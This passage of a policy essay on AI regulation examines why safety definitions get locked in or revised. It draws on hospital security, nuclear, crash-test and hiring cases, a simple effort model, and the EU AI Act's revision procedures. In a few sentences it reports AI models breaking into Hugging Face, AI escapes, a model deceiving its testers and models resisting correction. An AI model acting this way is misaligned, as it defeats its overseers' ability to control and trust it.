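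Ratings also don't force participants to choose between risks. A participant can give every risk a ten, but a company with 20 safety engineers can't assign all of them to every risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, makes the related point that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

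### Hospital security under a mandate

Some hospitals invested in computer security voluntarily and others under legal pressure, which allows a comparison that is not yet possible with AI companies. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied how both kinds of investment related to later security failures. Their sample covered 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*. They called an investment proactive if it came before a breach and reactive if it came afterwards.

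Proactive investment was associated with fewer failures, but the association was weaker under a legal mandate. In a version of the analysis that measures investment in money, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a failure rate about 4 percent lower without a mandate and about 1 percent lower with one. This difference is imprecisely estimated, with a standard error about half its size.

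One explanation is that organisations under a mandate aim to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats they face. This would be close to the narrowing that the lock-in claim describes. Extra spending may also have achieved less because the mandate had already dealt with the easier problems. The same analysis gives some support to this second explanation, since the mandate was associated with a failure rate about 79 percent lower. A regulator who read only that voluntary spending works better might drop a rule that was producing most of the benefit.

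Earlier work by the same researchers makes compliance look less useful. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance did not affect actual security in those with mature security operations. The study measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it, so the result could be another sign of false reassurance.

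Neither study compares the harms a mandate covered with the harms it left out. Both show how well security spending worked, but the lock-in claim is about which risks the spending addressed. It is also unclear whether an AI company preparing for a future rule would resemble the hospitals that spent voluntarily or those under a mandate. Its spending is voluntary, but if it designs its safeguards around the rule's list of harms, it may overlook other harms just as a hospital under a mandate might.

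### What γ would have to be

In the two-task model, if nothing but the reward changes, the effect on the unmeasured risk is a simple multiple of the effect on the measured one:

Δb = −γ × Δa

If a rule led a company to add ten people's worth of work on bias, work on deception would fall by five people's worth at γ = 0.5 and rise by the same amount at γ = −0.5. In the headline experiments, *a* is concern about existential harm and *b* is concern about immediate harm. The February results give γ = −0.18 ÷ 0.28, or about −0.6, though this treats ratings of concern as if they measured effort. The other findings give at most the sign of γ or a range for it.

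| Finding | γ that would produce it | What nobody appears to have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics staff add checks to a privacy review | Negative | Whether this also works for loss of control |
| Compliance arguments change products but do not help with wider concerns | About zero | Work on those concerns before and after |
| Papers on safety and ethics both increase | Anything below s/r | How much the return on safety research rose by itself |
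| Companies publish more on alignment and less on bias | Positive if the same researchers switched; otherwise possibly zero | Where the bias researchers went |
| Existential-risk headlines do not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm | Zero or negative | Whether stories about bias reduce concern about loss of control |
| Hospital security spending achieves less under a mandate | Positive if money moved from unlisted threats to listed ones; otherwise unknown | Spending on each kind of threat |

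The model uses the same γ in both directions, so evidence that work on extreme risks does not displace work on bias would also be evidence against displacement in the other direction. In real companies, the effect may be stronger in one direction, because a bias audit with a legal deadline can interrupt research on deception, which rarely has a deadline that could interrupt an audit.

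## Why some safety definitions changed and others stayed

Some of the safety definitions in the seven cases changed within three years, while others have stayed the same for about fifty. The table counts years from each definition's first publication, which for the EU was the 2021 proposal.

| Case | Who owned the definition | How early companies built to it | What it left out | What forced a change | Years to the change |
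|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling rule | The federal nuclear regulator | Mostly too late; many plants were already under way | Stuck valves, and operators who turn off the pumps | Three Mile Island | 6 for training and instruments; limits unchanged after 52 |
| Orange Book | The Defense Department | DEC began two years before publication | Tampering, outages, networks | European criteria, and buyers who ignored it | 16 |
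| Crash tests | IIHS | Mostly after publication | The front passenger's side and the back seat | IIHS's own research | 5 for the passenger's side; 27 for the back seat |
| Bias rules for hiring | Federal agencies, New York City, Colorado | Some vendors had audits ready when New York's law took effect | Accuracy for each group | Nothing yet for the ratio; Colorado's legislators repealed their law | Ratio unchanged after 48; Colorado 2 |
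| EU high-risk rules | Parliament, Council and Commission | Years before the duties apply | General-purpose models, and uses outside eight areas | Early criticism, then ChatGPT | Under 3 for a new chapter on models |
| China's content tests | The internet regulator and its standards committee | Months before the tests were final | Autonomy, deception, loss of control | Nothing yet | Unchanged after nearly 3 |
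| Frontier AI rules | AI companies, then the EU and two states | About two years before the rules | Gradual loss of control; bias is optional or absent | Nothing yet | Unchanged after 1 |

### Four explanations

The cost of refitting is the most obvious reason to keep an old definition. It clearly influenced the National Research Council committee, which wanted something broader than the Orange Book but also wanted to protect what companies had spent on it. The hiring and car cases contradict this explanation. New York did not require a significance test alongside the impact ratio, even though adding one would have cost almost nothing because both use the same counts. IIHS went on to test the other side of the car even though carmakers had needed to change the structure of 97 models for the small overlap test.

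Refitting costs may affect the form a change takes more than whether it happens. After Three Mile Island, regulators added training and instruments but kept the old limits. IIHS added a second dummy to its crash test, and the EU added a chapter to its AI Act. Only the Orange Book and Colorado's law were replaced outright, the Orange Book after most customers had learned to ignore it and Colorado's law before it had applied to anyone. So people seem to replace a definition when few others depend on it, and otherwise to keep it and add to it. This pattern has exceptions. China's standards committee, for example, could have added a 32nd risk to its list of 31 without changing the others, but did not.

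Legislators can also reduce refitting costs by exempting existing products. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a hiring system already on sale before December 2027 is exempt from those duties until its provider significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption makes the law easier for companies to accept, but it also gives them a reason to delay a redesign that might make the system safer.

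A body that controls a definition alone can change it quickly once it wants to, but it may go years without wanting to. IIHS needed no vote to test the passenger's side, yet it took 27 years to put a dummy in the back seat. The nuclear commissioners have had their staff's finished replacement for the cooling limits since 2016. The Defense Department owned the Orange Book outright and kept it for 19 years. By contrast, three EU institutions with different priorities agreed on duties for general-purpose models in under three years.

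Competition from other buyers or regulators best explains the decline of the Orange Book. It also explains why the Toyota RAV4 protected both front seats in the older crash test, which other countries ran on the right side of the car. Hiring software is the main counterexample, because the four-fifths ratio survived even though American courts already offered a rival measure. The reactor case also contradicts this explanation, since utilities had no other regulator to turn to, yet training and control rooms changed within two years of the accident. And buyers who leave may want a lower price rather than a broader definition, as the Orange Book's decline shows.

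Safety definitions can change without a visible accident. Three Mile Island is the only case in which a single accident forced the change. IIHS worked from crash statistics and its own tests. EU governments started discussing general-purpose models a year before ChatGPT, and California's governor signed SB 53 about ten months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

It may not be sufficient either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) describes a program that Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released in 1988 to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained. The internet's designers had written its early protocols for a small group of users who trusted one another, and by the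 time the network was commercial the flaws were effectively locked in. This case involves a network's design rather than a safety definition, and fixing the flaws would have meant changing machines all over the world, so the cost of refitting explains fairly well why they remained.

### The cases that nobody writes about

Seven cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations, and they are not a representative sample. Investigators read the nuclear regulator's files because a reactor had melted. If a narrow test happens to cover everything that matters, or officials quietly widen it in time, nobody holds an inquiry and usually nobody writes a book about it. The older cases therefore probably make definitions look more rigid than they normally are.

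Bommasani and colleagues mention California's data breach law in a footnote. The law requires companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information, and legislators have widened the kinds of information it covers several times as new threats appeared. The report also gives pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked, but it devotes much less space to them than to the internet, tobacco and oil.

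The AI cases have the opposite bias. The oldest AI-specific definition in the table dates from 2021, so none could have lasted as long as the cooling rule. China's list of 31 risks may last as long as the four-fifths ratio, or the committee may rewrite it next year.

### How officials can revise the AI rules

Most current AI rules include procedures for revising them. Nearly all of these procedures can change which systems a rule covers, but few can extend the rule to a new kind of risk.

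| What would change | Who decides | Could it add a new kind of risk? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No, only new uses within the eight areas | None by May 2026 |
| EU high-risk areas and banned practices | Parliament and the Council, by new legislation | Yes | A ban on AI-made sexual images, 2026 |
| EU computing threshold for models | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No, only which models count | None by July 2026 |
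| EU Code of Practice | Its drafters and the AI Office, with companies free not to sign | Yes | Apparently none |
| SB 53's definitions | California's legislature, on yearly advice from a state department | Not through the yearly review | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

The Commission changes the high-risk list through a delegated act, which amends details of a law and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight listed areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce people's overall protection.

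When the Commission judges how risky a use is, it has to consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. Autonomy can therefore count towards adding a hiring or border-control system to the high-risk list, but the Commission can't add a system from outside the eight areas, such as a coding agent, however autonomous it is.

The Commission may not be able to use this power yet, because the 2026 amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains *Article 7* to December 2027. The five-year delegation of power began in August 2024, so more than three years of it will have passed by then. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

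The Commission also has to assess once a year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing. It published the first assessment, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May. It had consulted national governments, collected 547 responses from companies, academics and others, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that relies mostly on news reports. About a fifth of the respondents wanted to extend the high-risk list or raised the possibility of new areas. The Commission proposed no changes to that list but marked several uses for monitoring, including debt collection and chatbots that offer emotional support.

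The European Commission's main reason was that the high-risk rules did not apply yet, so nobody had any experience of their gaps. That is reasonable, but it means the list is least likely to change while companies are preparing for it. The Commission also excluded hypothetical incidents and analysed only those in which damage had occurred or been reasonably likely. A near miss like the one at Davis-Besse might have counted, but a laboratory finding that a model deceives its testers probably would not. The review covered incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, so it could not include the escapes that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026.

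The Act's larger reviews come later. Under the review clause, which the European Commission has published online as *Article 112*, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether the list needs new areas, and by 2 August 2029 on the Act as a whole. It must then repeat both reviews every four years. Either review could lead the Commission to propose extending the law to a new kind of risk, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass the change.

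Legislation has so far been a faster route to change than the yearly review. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 and it was in force eight months later, while the first review took about a year from its first consultations to publication. The review identified the gap in the law on sexual images, but Parliament voted on the amendment less than four weeks later, so legislators were probably already closing that gap. They were also hurrying to act before the original high-risk deadline, so they may not move as fast again.

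The amendment shows what legislators were focused on in 2026. Its recitals describe the high-risk requirements as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders, and a lack of transparency. Unpredictable behaviour is the closest of these to loss of control, and the recital does not mention deception. The European Union did add a category that includes "Agentic AI", but only to a list of technologies that an inspection body may be qualified to check.

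The Commission can change the computing threshold for general-purpose models, and add benchmarks to it, by delegated act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the original figure of 10²⁵ operations. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission should adjust the figure as hardware and algorithms improve. Changing it would affect which models are covered, but not which risks their providers must assess.

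The Code of Practice is the easiest place to add a risk, because the four mandatory risks are listed there and not in the Act. The AI Office is supposed to encourage reviews of such codes as appropriate, but the Act sets no date for them. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, so a revision now has one fewer step. But a company could refuse to sign a version with a fifth risk, as Meta refused to sign the first version.

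SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to update three definitions that determine who has to comply: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators who wanted to add gradual loss of control, for example, would have to do so on their own initiative.

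### Proposals for rules that are easier to revise

Bommasani and colleagues finished their report three months before California's governor signed SB 53. They recommended that officials be able to change what a threshold measures as well as update the number. They would use computing power only as an easy first filter, partly because it doesn't show how people will use a model.

The measures most closely tied to harm become available last. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, but it can test a model's dangerous abilities only once the model exists, and count its users only after release. A rule that applies from the start of training therefore has to rely on computing power, which is a fairly poor proxy for harm. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned against ordinary measures of company size, because small companies can build influential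 models. SB 53 uses such measures alongside its computing threshold, though the yearly review at least gives the state a regular chance to reconsider both.

Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, doubt that better numbers would be enough. Regulators developed audits and impact assessments for predictive systems. Each of these systems does one task, so an evaluator knows what to measure and can compare its answers with known outcomes. A generative model has no single task, and its behaviour changes with the instructions and extra training that customers give it. Wang and colleagues would regulate particular uses and their effects, and use technical proxies sparingly.

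That would work for a model that screens tenants or drafts contracts. It would work less well for loss of control, because a model that resists correction may do so in any use, including the developer's own tests. It would also move the law back towards the use-based design of the EU's 2021 proposal, which did not address general-purpose models.

Another proposal is to keep definitions out of statutes. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want regulators to be able to update definitions faster than legislators can. They also want governments to build expertise, reporting channels and testing capacity before they know which rules they will need. They expect this to cost taxpayers some money and companies very little. The EU has already delegated some of its definitions to the Commission, but the Commission had not changed them by mid-2026, so the legal power alone achieves little.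 Winter and Bullock could fairly reply that the Commission lacked evidence, which is why they want governments to start collecting it early.

It is harder to say how much evidence should justify a revision. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared how officials could revise four AI frameworks: the EU AI Act, China's interim measures, an American executive order and a voluntary American risk framework. None specified what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules written to cover every contingency will fail. But they think regulators should sometimes act on interim results, such as early signs of a dangerous ability in a test. The Commission required much stronger evidence in its first review.

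The argument for acting early comes from pandemics. When harm spreads through connected systems, delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of acting early, such as an extra safeguard, often only adds up. This argument is persuasive for a single safeguard that a regulator can later drop, but less so for a definition. If the lock-in theory is right, a mistaken early definition also does more harm as more companies, auditors and customers adopt it.

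### What companies do when they expect a revision

The main objection to adaptable rules is that companies will wait to comply. If a standard may change next year, a company that builds to it now might have to redo the work. Some companies that acted early have probably wasted effort already, by writing documents for Colorado's first AI law or training their staff to a level that the EU's AI Act no longer requires.

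The two-task model can include this. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that a revision will make its early work on the measured risk worthless. The expected reward then falls from *r* to (1 − *p*)*r*, and the company's best choices become

a = (1 + (1 − p)r − γ) / (1 − γ²)

b = (1 − γ(1 + (1 − p)r)) / (1 − γ²)

In the earlier case of competing tasks, with r = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, a company that is sure the rule will stay puts effort of 1.33 into the measured risk and 0.33 into the unmeasured one. With an even chance of revision, these become 1.00 and 0.50. The objection is right that early investment falls, but effort on the unmeasured risk rises because a less certain reward draws less effort away from it. If the tasks help each other, with γ = −0.5, the chance of revision lowers effort on both risks, from 2.67 to 2.33 on the measured one and from 2.33 to 2.17 on the unmeasured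 one.

The model leaves out the company's ability to choose work that would be useful under any version of the rule, such as better logs. Carmakers seem to have chosen such work when they improved passenger airbags for two tests that were still only possibilities. IIHS has also repeatedly changed its tests and award criteria, and many carmakers still redesign their cars to win the awards.

A company's incentive to wait depends largely on whether a revision replaces the old requirements or adds to them. If the EU added a test for deception, Workday's bias checks would still count, so *p* would be close to zero and the company would have little reason to wait. But adding requirements can cause problems too, as the Kemeny Commission found when it examined the length and complexity of American nuclear regulations.
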